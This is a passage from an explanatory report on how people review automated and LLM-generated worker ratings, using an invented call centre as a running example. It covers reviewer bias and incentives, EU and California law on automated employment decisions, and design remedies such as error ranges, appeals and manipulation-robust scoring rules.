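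The data from 445 managers fit the second pattern. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed 6% to 7% less time, or about six days less for someone who would otherwise have stayed 99. Hoffman and colleagues also followed some applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed roughly 14% longer than the red applicant did, and yellows roughly 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate is imprecise.

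In the six firms that supplied figures on output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in the job in return for faster workers, although these estimates are also noisy.

The biggest weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they included only cases with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. Another weakness is that nobody randomly assigned managers to use more or less discretion. The study also compares managers' average behaviour, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent decisions.

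In the call centre, a reviewer could do this sort of damage by overturning flags on agents she likes. If she overturned half of the right flags but only a fifth of the wrong ones, about 33 wrong flags and 13 right ones would remain. Mistakes would then make up 72% of dismissals, compared with 62% if nobody had reviewed the flags.

### From choosing applicants to judging employees

All four studies concern people who choose whom to hire, contact or lend to. None tests a manager reviewing an employee's performance score or a teacher reviewing an automated grade. Their percentages therefore can't predict how many of the 41 wrong flags a call-centre reviewer would catch, and there are reasons to think the reviewer could do better or worse than the people in the studies.

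A reviewer of past work can check a score against the work itself. If the grader marks an agent as having failed to confirm a customer's address, the reviewer can check the transcript in a minute, and a teacher can reread an essay. A recruiter can't do this because the applicant hasn't done the job yet. Hiring studies may therefore understate what a well-equipped reviewer of performance could achieve.

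A manager may also know the employee, which can help or harm. The recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' study generally didn't supervise the people they hired. A manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled work. Hoffman and colleagues cite Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), who found that managers' discretion over performance management can be valuable in a skilled service profession. But knowing an employee can also lead a manager to favour her. One Amazon worker thought her manager corrected an error in her record because they got on well, and a colleague who didn't get on with the manager might not have had the same help.

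The decisions also feel different, because a recruiter who follows a recommendation rejects a stranger, while a reviewer who confirms a flag may end a colleague's job. This might make the reviewer more willing to overrule the machine, and human supervisors do tend to be generous when their ratings have consequences. Such generosity would save some of the 41, but also some of the 25.

The appeals by teachers in Washington, DC, are closer to the call centre's situation, although those ratings came mostly from human observers. Far fewer appeals succeeded in the second year than in the first, and the ratings are unlikely to have become almost perfect in twelve months. But nobody knows how many of those teachers deserved a better rating, so we can't tell from the success rates whether the appeals were decided well.

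The safest lesson to carry over is that a recommendation influences reviewers most when they have little other information. It is still unknown how much it influences a manager who has transcripts and time, and who knows the agent personally.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Lack of time is the most obvious cause. The call centre's reviewer has about 36 minutes per flag. If a transcript takes 6 minutes to read, she can read six of the thousands of calls an agent may take in a quarter. Scores for individual calls vary by about 15 points, so even if she marks all six perfectly, their average will typically be about 6 points off the agent's average for the quarter, and she can't tell whether the agent deserved a 58 or a 62. Kaya and Bogers think time pressure may explain why the Danish ratios varied so much from month to month, because Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each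 vacancy in busy periods.

More time wouldn't help much if the reviewer spent it on the wrong evidence. If a bad quarter caused the flag, every transcript from that quarter may show a difficult call, so a reviewer who reads 60 of them could become more confident in a flag that is wrong.

She would do better to look up the agent's score for the previous quarter. If she confirms a flag only when the two quarters average below 60, she will leave about 17 wrong flags and 23 right ones, assuming agents' true levels haven't changed and each quarter's luck is independent. This takes a few seconds per agent and removes more wrong flags than the careful reviewer did at the start, while keeping about as many right ones. The previous quarter's score helps because it reflects different luck, whereas rereading the same calls mostly repeats the grader's work.

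Even a reviewer with time and information may stop using them if the machine seems reliable, which is one route to automation bias. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, a pattern he calls "falling asleep at the wheel". Wilson and colleagues cite other research in which people over-relied on AI less often when the task was easy. A borderline flag is hard to judge, so a tired reviewer is likely to defer to the machine.

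Reviewers rarely find out that they have been too trusting. In interviews, the professionals in the European experiment complained that they got no feedback on whether their own decisions or the AI's had turned out well. The problem is even worse for a call-centre reviewer, because when she wrongly confirms a flag, the agent leaves and there are no later calls to reveal the mistake. She could confirm dozens of wrong flags without seeing any reason to trust the software less. She is more likely to learn from wrongly overturning a flag, because the agent's poor scores will probably continue.

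Some reviewers don't feel entitled to disagree. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a whole profession, but if a company buys an expensive grader and tells staff that it is objective, a junior reviewer may reasonably conclude that the company wants her to sign off on the scores more than it wants her opinion. Whether that sign-off legally counts as human review is a separate question.

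Fear of blame can push a reviewer in the same direction. An agent who scored 58 has about a 25% chance of truly being below 60. If the reviewer overturns the flag, she runs a 25% risk that the agent will keep doing badly and that she will be blamed for keeping the agent on. If she confirms it, she has a 75% chance of being wrong, but she is blamed only if somebody discovers the mistake. If the blame is equally bad in both cases, confirming is safer for her unless more than a third of wrongful dismissals are discovered. This is a calculation about incentives, not an experimental finding, but it suggests how a reviewer who privately doubts most flags could still approve nearly all of them.

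Lastly, an employer may also score the reviewers. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to approve a flag and 40 to overturn one, because overturning requires a written justification. A reviewer who approves all 67 flags closes 12 an hour, while the careful reviewer, who overturns 23, closes about 3.5. If the company ranks its reviewers by flags closed per hour, she will rank near the bottom, and her manager may be notified that she may need coaching.

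## What the law requires of the human who decides

A reviewer who approves all 67 flags in the invented call centre without opening a transcript has, on paper, reviewed every one. Whether this satisfies the law depends on where the agents work, who employs them and what the company does with their scores. These are the main rules and their status in December 2026:

| Rule | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 |
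|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Anyone whose personal data the law covers | In force since 2018 |
| The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Workers, job applicants and students, among others | Start date is now 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 |
| The EU's Platform Work Directive | People who find work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo | The deadline for national laws was 2 December, but only three countries had them by late November |
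| California's SB 947 | Employees in California | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| Due process under the US Constitution | Public employees with a legal claim to their jobs | In force |

### When a human has to be involved

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal qualifies, and the loss of daytime shifts might. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis at work, since an agent who fears for her job can't easily refuse. An employer that relies on consent or a contract must still let her give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

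Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might try to avoid it by having somebody approve each result. A 2023 ruling by the CJEU, the EU's highest court, made this harder (*Case C‑634/21*, usually known as the SCHUFA case). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report on her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

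The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it wouldn't have the information.

The Court didn't set a percentage for "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave, so a worker using the ruling would probably need similar evidence about her employer. If the call centre bought its scores from another firm and its reviewer confirmed 66 of 67 flags, that would look a lot like "almost all cases". If the reviewer overturned 23 of them, as the careful reviewer did, the worker's argument would be much weaker.

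The comparison with a credit agency is imperfect because SCHUFA decides for itself how to use people's data, whereas a software vendor usually processes data on the employer's instructions. The employer would then be responsible for both the score and the dismissal, and it is unsettled whether an internal score counts as a separate decision. An agent could still argue that her dismissal was solely automated because the reviewer added nothing to the decision.

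The Platform Work Directive requires a human being to decide whether to restrict, suspend or close someone's account, end their contract or do anything equally harmful to them. The rule covers self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees.

But a directive needs national laws to put it into effect. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in late November that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed them, and that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. When the deadline arrived, the European Commission urged governments to act swiftly, according to The Brussels Times. The Commission can take late countries to court, and in 2025 the CJEU fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. A courier can't normally enforce the directive against a private company until her country passes its law, so Article 22 remains her main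 protection.

California's law bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely *primarily* on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers statistical models and data analytics as well as AI, so the law can apply to a score that doesn't come from a language model.

The ban on sole reliance may affect relatively few decisions. Supporters of the bill cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those let it decide without human input. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes these figures without checking them. If they are right, about 12% of managers let AI decide alone. For the 48% who use AI with some human input, the law's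 effect depends on what counts as relying primarily on a system and on what the human then has to do.

### What the human has to do

Uber closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost the drivers significant income (WageIndicator, *April 2023*, 2023), and told them that the decision was final (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*). Uber argued that humans had taken part in the decisions, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their reviews were only a symbolic act (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

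The drivers had asked for information, so winning didn't automatically give them their work back. Uber was slow to provide the information, and in October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union behind the case, reports that the order concerned just two drivers.

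On the same day as the Uber ruling, the appeal court decided a case about Ola. Its drivers wanted information about their fraud probability scores, their earnings profiles and how the company allocated rides, according to WageIndicator. The court treated the fraud scores as automated decisions, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling. The finding about symbolic reviews came from the Uber fraud case, so it isn't evidence about Ola's staff.

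European data protection regulators had already said in their guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018, that a real review should be done by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A call-centre reviewer who can overturn any flag but has time to read only six transcripts has the authority but can hardly consider all the relevant data.

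#### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate workers' performance, allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or decide on promotion or dismissal. In education, high-risk systems include those that decide on admissions, assign people to schools or courses, evaluate what they have learned or assess what level of education they should receive. LLM graders for calls and for essays would therefore both be high-risk.

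The Act doesn't require a human to make each of these decisions. Article 14 requires vendors to build their systems so that people can understand, overrule and stop them. Article 26 requires the employers and schools that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system and to keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system.

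Neither article sets a minimum time per case. A company could train its reviewer, give her an override button and still leave her 11 minutes for each flag. She might argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but courts can't settle that before the duties apply in December 2027. Even then, a system already on the market will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly.

The Platform Work Directive goes further in protecting reviewers. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems and must give those staff the authority to override automated decisions. A platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for using it. This would help a reviewer whose employer ranks her by flags closed per hour, if she could show that her low rank was a penalty for overturning flags. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems' decisions at least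 every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

#### Corroboration in California

SB 947 is more specific about evidence. If an employer relies primarily on a score, a human must corroborate the decision using the data behind the score or other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the score to discipline or dismiss anyone if the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or concludes that the score is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. This means that a flag can't take effect by default if nobody reviews it.

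But the reviewer may corroborate a score with the same data that produced it. The June 2026 version of the bill required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted text doesn't. A reviewer who only rereads the calls behind a flag would seem to comply, even though checking the previous quarter's score would catch far more mistakes.

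The law doesn't define "primarily", and litigation will probably test its meaning, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Suppose a manager gives the score 40% of the weight in a dismissal, a supervisor's evaluation 30% and repeat calls 30%. The score is the largest factor but accounts for less than half the weight, so a court could decide either way. If the supervisor looked at the score before writing the evaluation, the score may have influenced 70% of the decision.

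Employers have some reason to be cautious. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employee may never find out that there was a score, because the employer has to notify her only if it relied primarily on the system, and the employer itself judges whether it did.

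The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If the call centre dismissed all 67 flagged agents without corroboration, and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $33,500, which might be less than the cost of reviewing the cases properly. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so the total could be much higher. An earlier version of the bill would have let workers sue for damages, but lawmakers removed that provision (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, employees may still try to sue under another state law, which lets them enforce parts of the labour code.

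### What the person who was scored can demand

It is hard to contest a score without knowing how it was produced. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The credit firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was good, which contradicted the refusal.

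The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data in an automated decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because ordinary people wouldn't find either concise and intelligible. Telling someone how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If a company says the information includes a trade secret, an authority or court has to balance the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

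The agent who scored 58 could get a fairly simple explanation of this kind. Each yes from the grader is worth 5 points, so she would have reached 60 with one more yes in two out of every five calls. The company could add which questions she failed most often. The explanation would help her improve or dispute particular marks, but she wouldn't learn from it that luck typically moves a quarterly score by about 5.5 points. The Court's description of the explanation doesn't require a company to disclose the margin of error.

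This right also depends on the decision being automated. If an employer adds a genuine human review, it may no longer owe the agent that explanation, so better oversight could leave her with less information. She can still ask for the personal data that the employer holds on her.

Article 86 of the AI Act should narrow this gap, because it also covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Someone significantly affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use this right, because the article relies on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, which is part of the postponed rules.

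Under the Platform Work Directive, workers can ask for an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system makes or supports. If a platform closes an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must give a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

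California offers less. An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must state that a human corroborated the result and name a contact for questions. She can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of her data that the system used. The June version would have given her the last 12 months of that data itself, the system's output and the vendor's name. Under the enacted text, she might learn that the system used her call transcripts but not that she scored 58.

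#### The Houston teachers

American public employees can use a much older argument, that the government can't take away a protected job without due process, or fair procedure. Houston's school district used value-added scores in decisions to dismiss teachers. SAS, the company that calculated the scores, kept its software and methods secret, so teachers couldn't check their own results. The district also told them that correcting one teacher's score would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's scores.

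In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them dismissed. But he rejected their claim that the scores were too poor a measure for the district to use at all, since the Constitution allows governments to use fairly imprecise measures. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers couldn't verify.

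Because the case was settled, no court finally decided whether dismissing people over secret scores is unconstitutional. The judge's reasoning also does more to protect teachers from scores they can't check than from scores that are often wrong. If SAS had published everything, a teacher could have confirmed that it had calculated her score correctly and still lost her job because of an unlucky class. An agent in a private call centre couldn't use this argument, because due process limits only governments.

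### Scores that influence a decision without making it

Many scores never formally decide anything. How far each rule reaches depends on how the employer uses them:

| Rule | A reviewer confirms nearly every dismissal flag | A manager genuinely weighs the score against other evidence before a dismissal | A panel uses the score to choose whom to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably applies | Probably doesn't apply | May apply if the panel follows the score almost automatically |
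| AI Act | Applies from December 2027 | Applies from December 2027 | Applies from December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Applies to platform work, given a national law | Applies to platform work, given a national law | Applies to platform work, given a national law |
| SB 947 | Applies from July 2027 | Applies only if reliance is "primary" | Doesn't apply |
| US due process | Applies to protected public jobs | May apply to protected public jobs | Rarely applies |

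Other parts of the GDPR cover scores even where Article 22 doesn't. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and bars organisations from reusing it in ways incompatible with the original purpose. If a call centre collects scores for coaching and later uses them to choose whom to lay off, an agent could object to the reuse even if a human made the final choice carefully.

The AI Act has the widest reach, because it classifies systems meant to evaluate workers' performance as high-risk whatever the employer does with the result. It exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only do preparatory work. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, however, and the EU's definition of profiling includes evaluating someone's performance at work. A chatbot that only corrects the grammar of a finished review might be exempt, but one that assesses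 an employee from a manager's notes probably wouldn't be. A simple count of calls per hour would fall outside the Act because it involves no AI.

California's SB 947 covers fewer decisions. The employer could promote the 20 agents with the highest scores without anyone checking those scores. It could also move agents who scored below 60 to night shifts, unless a court considered this discipline. An agent who resigned as a result might have no claim under SB 947, because the employer had not dismissed her.

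A broader 2025 bill, SB 7, would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including evaluations and promotions, and required notice before most uses of automated systems, according to the National Law Review. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He agreed that unregulated use could harm workers, but objected that the bill would impose notices on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed barring employers from using customer ratings as a system's main input, because ratings can help reward good workers. He further objected that forthcoming state privacy rules partly covered the subject, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025).

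SB 947 became even narrower before it passed. The June version covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts, but the enacted law protects only employees, so it would not help a ride-hailing driver who works as a contractor. The June version also banned using predictions about workers' behaviour in employment decisions. The enacted law has a much narrower ban, on predicting and punishing workers' use of their legal rights, so an employer may still score agents on how likely they are to resign. Unions can also agree to waive the law in a contract that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

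Article 22 could turn out to cover more everyday decisions. In a Dutch collective claim in 2026, WIE International argues that Uber violates the article when its software sets drivers' pay and assigns trips. If the claim succeeds, companies may have to justify automated decisions that they make thousands of times a day and that people could not practically review one by one.

The Platform Work Directive bans platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems in any way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their health and safety. The ban applies even if the platform makes no decision about a worker. Human Rights Watch describes gig workers who accepted unsafe orders because of ratings, bonuses and other pressures from algorithms. A delivery company could break the rule through such pressure without ever suspending anyone. But the directive doesn't define undue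 pressure, and the rule protects only people in an employment relationship, so a self-employed courier couldn't rely on it.

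## Ways to design a rating system so that people can correct it

An employer can obey every rule about automated decisions and still dismiss dozens of agents because of one unlucky quarter. The law largely leaves employers to decide what a score measures, what a reviewer looks at and how a worker disputes a result. Field experiments support a few of the possible designs, but most of the others are based on arithmetic, theory or what reviewers say they need.

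### What goes into the score

*Several measures* make gaming harder, provided that honest work raises all of them and each trick raises only one. They can also reduce luck. If the invented call centre averaged the grader's score with a second measure that was equally reliable and had independent errors, reliability would rise from 0.7 to

2 × 0.7 ÷ (1 + 0.7) = 0.82

A faulty product would probably lower both measures in the same quarter, so the real gain would be smaller. Teachers' ratings improved under IMPACT, the Washington, D.C. program that combined several measures, but the program's coaching and pay rises may explain part of the improvement. Each extra measure also requires more monitoring and adds another weight to argue about.

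*Error ranges* would show how little separates people with similar scores. Instead of reporting that the agent who scored 58 ranks about 955th out of 1,000, which sounds damning, the company could tell her manager there is a 90% chance that her true level is between 56 and 71. It could also flag agents only if their true level is more likely than not to be below 60, which means a score below about 53.6. The number of flags would fall from 67 to about 16, of which 11 would be right and 5 wrong.

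The drawback is that about 25 agents who are truly below the line would go unflagged. The range also reflects only chance, so it would be just as narrow if the grader marked every non-native speaker down by six points. It would take an experiment to find out whether managers make fairer decisions when they see a range instead of a rank.

*Keeping coaching data out of dismissal decisions* lets a coach use a harsh grader without putting anyone's job at risk. The company could show the coaching marks only to the agent and her coach, and collect separate evidence for dismissals. Agents would then have less reason to hide a weakness or avoid the dashboard. The evidence for this is thin. Cincinnati's teachers improved under evaluations with mostly informal consequences, but nobody there compared separate records with shared ones. The company would also have to pay for two sets of records and would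 need a written exception for problems such as fraud that a coach discovers.

#### Replacing five stars with a thumb

When customers do the rating, the scale can affect who suffers from their prejudices. On the home-services platform in Jun and colleagues' *Nature* study, the 9% pay gap between white and non-white workers closed after the platform replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The data cover 100,759 completed jobs in the United States and Canada, according to Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system*. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* reports that white workers were 3.5 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to get five stars under the old scale. It also says that the change eliminated the disparity "for new workers", a qualification that most summaries omit.

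The platform switched scales without announcing it, so customers couldn't have changed their behaviour in advance. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* suggests why the change worked. A customer with a mild prejudice can give a good worker four stars and still feel generous, though four is a low rating on a platform where most people give five. Fewer customers will give that worker a thumbs down, because it would mean calling good work bad.

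Online experiments supported this explanation. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality tended to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale, but their beliefs affected their ratings less when they used thumbs up or down. They also rated non-white workers more favourably on the five-star scale when the researchers told them to consider only whether the work was good or bad. An employer that wants to keep a detailed scale could therefore try clearer instructions first.

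Thumbs up or down gives less detail than stars. If 95% of a worker's customers are satisfied, luck will typically move the result by about 2 percentage points over 100 jobs, so the platform can't reliably distinguish that worker from one who satisfies 97%. The researchers reply that customers never agreed on the difference between four stars and five. For employers who need more detail, they propose several well-defined yes-or-no questions. The call centre's grader already works like this, but its designers combine the 20 answers into a score out of 100, and a worker's job can depend on whether that score is 59 or 61.

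The field result covers only male workers on one platform, and the researchers call for replication. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale also can't remove a bias that makes customers rate good work as bad. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence for an inexpensive remedy, because the study tracked actual ratings and pay.

### Giving reviewers the means to disagree

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience what would help them oversee an AI that marks students' work. The participants, psychology researchers and computer science students, worked in four groups of three. They received 82 answers to test questions, a sample solution and the points OpenAI's o4-mini had awarded, and had 20 minutes to look for grading mistakes.

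Most of them began marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. With less than 15 seconds per answer, they couldn't do this properly and found it inefficient and frustrating. Afterwards they thought it would be better to concentrate on the answers where a mistake was most likely or would do the most harm, such as unusual answers, answers with no points or full points, and cases where a few missing points would make a student fail.

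The choice of which answers to check also affected how participants felt. One checked answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed by mistake and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group. A call centre could use this by asking reviewers to look for agents who were flagged by mistake, though reviewers who enjoy clearing people may also remove some correct flags.

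Participants wanted to know exactly what their job was, where the AI was weak and how it had reached its marks. They also wanted work that made a difference and some contact with other reviewers. The ideal screens they drew on paper included filters, progress bars, a separate area for borderline cases and ways to see how confident the AI was. One group added a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers. Faas and colleagues turned the results into twelve design considerations and warned that a human-like AI may make reviewers feel more connected but also more biased.

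The workshops produced opinions and paper sketches, so they don't show that any of these screens would help a reviewer catch more mistakes. Two groups left out the "accept" button so that reviewers wouldn't feel they had to re-mark everything, and the AI's mark stood unless somebody changed it. This may suit test answers, but it would be dangerous in a dismissal case. In the call centre, a flag that no one has reviewed should lapse.

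#### A judgement before the score

If a reviewer has to *record her own judgement before she sees the score*, the score can't influence that judgement. She might read a selection of an agent's calls, write down whether the work is acceptable and why, and only then look at the grader's marks and reasons. She still gets the explanations that Faas and colleagues' participants wanted, and can use them to check the view she has already formed.

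Even with the number hidden, she would know that every agent scored below 60 if the company sent her only flagged agents. The company would also have to mix in some unflagged agents without saying which they are. If it added 20 of them to the 67 flagged agents, about 77% of her cases would still be flagged, so she could guess that a given agent was flagged but couldn't be sure.

The evidence for having reviewers form their own judgement first is indirect. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the professionals stated their preferences first and mostly resisted the AI's advice, but they had biases of their own, so an independent judgement isn't necessarily a better one. The reviewer also has to do the work herself, which is slow, so the method makes sense for 67 possible dismissals but not for every call.

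#### Evidence, time and authority

*Independent evidence* gives a reviewer a reason to disagree with the automated rating. The previous quarter's score is the easiest to obtain. The number of repeat calls can show whether an agent solved problems that the grader's questions missed, and the agent may know that the company sent her every customer with a lost parcel. The main drawback is the effort of gathering this evidence, although using agents' own accounts can also favor those who argue well.

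If *enough time* means two hours for each of 67 flags, the reviewer needs 134 hours a quarter, more than three times the 40 she has now. She shouldn't spend both hours on transcripts. She can read ten in an hour, but their average would still typically be almost 5 points off the agent's average for the quarter. If she takes five from this quarter and five from the last, she will at least see the agent under different conditions. She can spend the second hour on the other evidence, a conversation with the agent, and written reasons.

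*Authority to overrule without penalty* requires more than an override button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers in fields from computer science to law, says that people can intervene only if they understand when they need to and have the control to do it. An employer that gives a reviewer responsibility without that control creates an illusion of human oversight. According to Sterz and co-authors, cited by Faas and colleagues, an effective overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to do the job, and be motivated to do it properly.

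The call centre could start by requiring the same written reasons for confirming a flag as for overturning it, so that confirming is no longer quicker. It could also stop ranking reviewers by flags closed per hour, and protect them from blame when a reasonable decision turns out badly. Some reviewers will use this freedom badly, like the recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' study who overruled a test and hired people who left sooner. The company should therefore track what happens to agents whose flags a reviewer overturns, and discuss any pattern across many cases with her instead of penalising her for one.

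### What workers can see, dispute and choose

An agent often knows things about a call that aren't in the transcript. If she has *access to her data*, including her transcripts and the grader's answer to each question, she can point out that it marked her down for not verifying an address that the customer had already confirmed by text message. The company already stores most of this information, so giving her access takes fairly little work. But transcripts contain customers' personal details, and someone has to remove those details or control who reads the transcripts.

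*Appeals* let people use that knowledge to correct ratings. They work best when they are heard before the dismissal takes effect, by a reviewer who didn't confirm the original flag. Pannini and Benassi's findings suggest that workers resent scores less if they can challenge them, but don't show that appeals make the scores more accurate.

A company should also *publish how many people appeal and how often they succeed*. Suppose 30 of the 67 flagged agents appeal and 12 succeed. That is 40% of appeals but only 18% of flags, and a company that published only one rate could choose whichever sounded better. About 41 of the 67 flags each quarter are wrong, so if the published figures showed only one or two flags overturned a year, agents could reasonably suspect that the appeals were a formality.

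As in Washington, a sharp fall in the rate of successful appeals could mean that the ratings have improved or that the panel has become stricter. A published rate can also become a target, so that panels reject good appeals in a month when they have already granted many. To guard against this, an outsider could decide a random sample of old appeals again without knowing the original results. That would add to the cost, and publishing a high success rate would encourage more people to appeal.

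Workers can also have *a say in choosing the criteria*. A customer service agent could tell the designers that checking on a refund takes ten minutes and prevents two angry calls, so a score that ignores it will discourage people from doing it. In principle, such advice should reduce the neglect of unmeasured work. But consulting workers slows decisions, and some of their advice will be self-interested. Day staff might vote for criteria that are easy to meet by day but hard at night, and everyone has a reason to prefer lenient criteria. Faas and colleagues' workshops didn't test this idea, because they included the people who check grades but not the students who receive them.

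### The dispute over disclosure

Publishing the criteria lets workers challenge mistakes, but it also shows them what to fake. If a call centre announces that it rewards agents who summarise the next steps, an agent can dispute her mark when the system misses her summary, but a colleague can learn to recite a summary that helps nobody. Employers often respond by keeping the criteria secret and changing them when too many people work them out.

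Keeping a rating rule secret can fail suddenly. In Kenya, many people borrow through apps that judge them by how they use their phones. One fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in one day. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts this case from Bloomberg, then tests an alternative rule that still works reasonably well when people know it.

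They also simulated an institution that keeps updating its rule. The rule alternated between giving a lot of weight to a behaviour that people could easily fake and giving it much less. Each version looked accurate on the data used to design it but did badly once people responded. The researchers chose numbers that make faking especially damaging, so the simulation shows only that regular updates can fail.

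#### How a manipulation-resistant rule works

An ordinary statistical rule assumes that people's behaviour will stay the same. If *y* is the right decision about someone and *x* is a behaviour that helps to predict it, the rule uses the numbers *a* and *b* that minimise the average of

(*y* − *a* − *b x*)²

But if each unit of *x* brings a person a reward of *b*, she has a reason to produce more of it. Björkegren and colleagues assume that she will change it by *b* ÷ *c*, where *c* measures how hard the behaviour is to change. Their *strategy-robust* rule takes this response into account in advance, by minimising the average of

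(*y* − *a* − *b*(*x* + *b*/*c*))²

The main difficulty is that some people can fake a behaviour much more easily than others can. If everyone added exactly ten phone calls, the designer could subtract ten. Because people fake by different amounts, a behaviour becomes a less accurate measure of them once the system rewards it. The robust rule therefore usually gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to fake, but it may give them more weight if the institution wants to select the people who fake them most easily.

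#### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. In some weeks participants were paid just for taking part, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example by offering 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call they received. Comparing the two kinds of week showed how hard each behaviour was to change. People could easily send more texts, but calls were harder to change because they cost more. Almost nobody could change the average length of their calls.

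In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it "guessed" that they had a high income, were intelligent or had some other characteristic. The researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary rule or a robust one, and randomly chose who would be told how their rule worked. According to the online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues (2026), those told how it worked saw the formula in plain language, such as 5 shillings more for every 10 calls they made, and could move sliders to see what they would earn. The researchers used whole numbers because people in focus groups had struggled with decimals.

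At the start of the study, high earners made more calls and, other things equal, sent fewer texts. The ordinary rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With a *c* of 0.035 for texts, the model predicts that a typical person would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035). The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, for a predicted drop of about 3 texts. It kept most of the reward for calls, because calls were harder to fake.

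For all the characteristics together, the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them was:

| | Secret rule | Disclosed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

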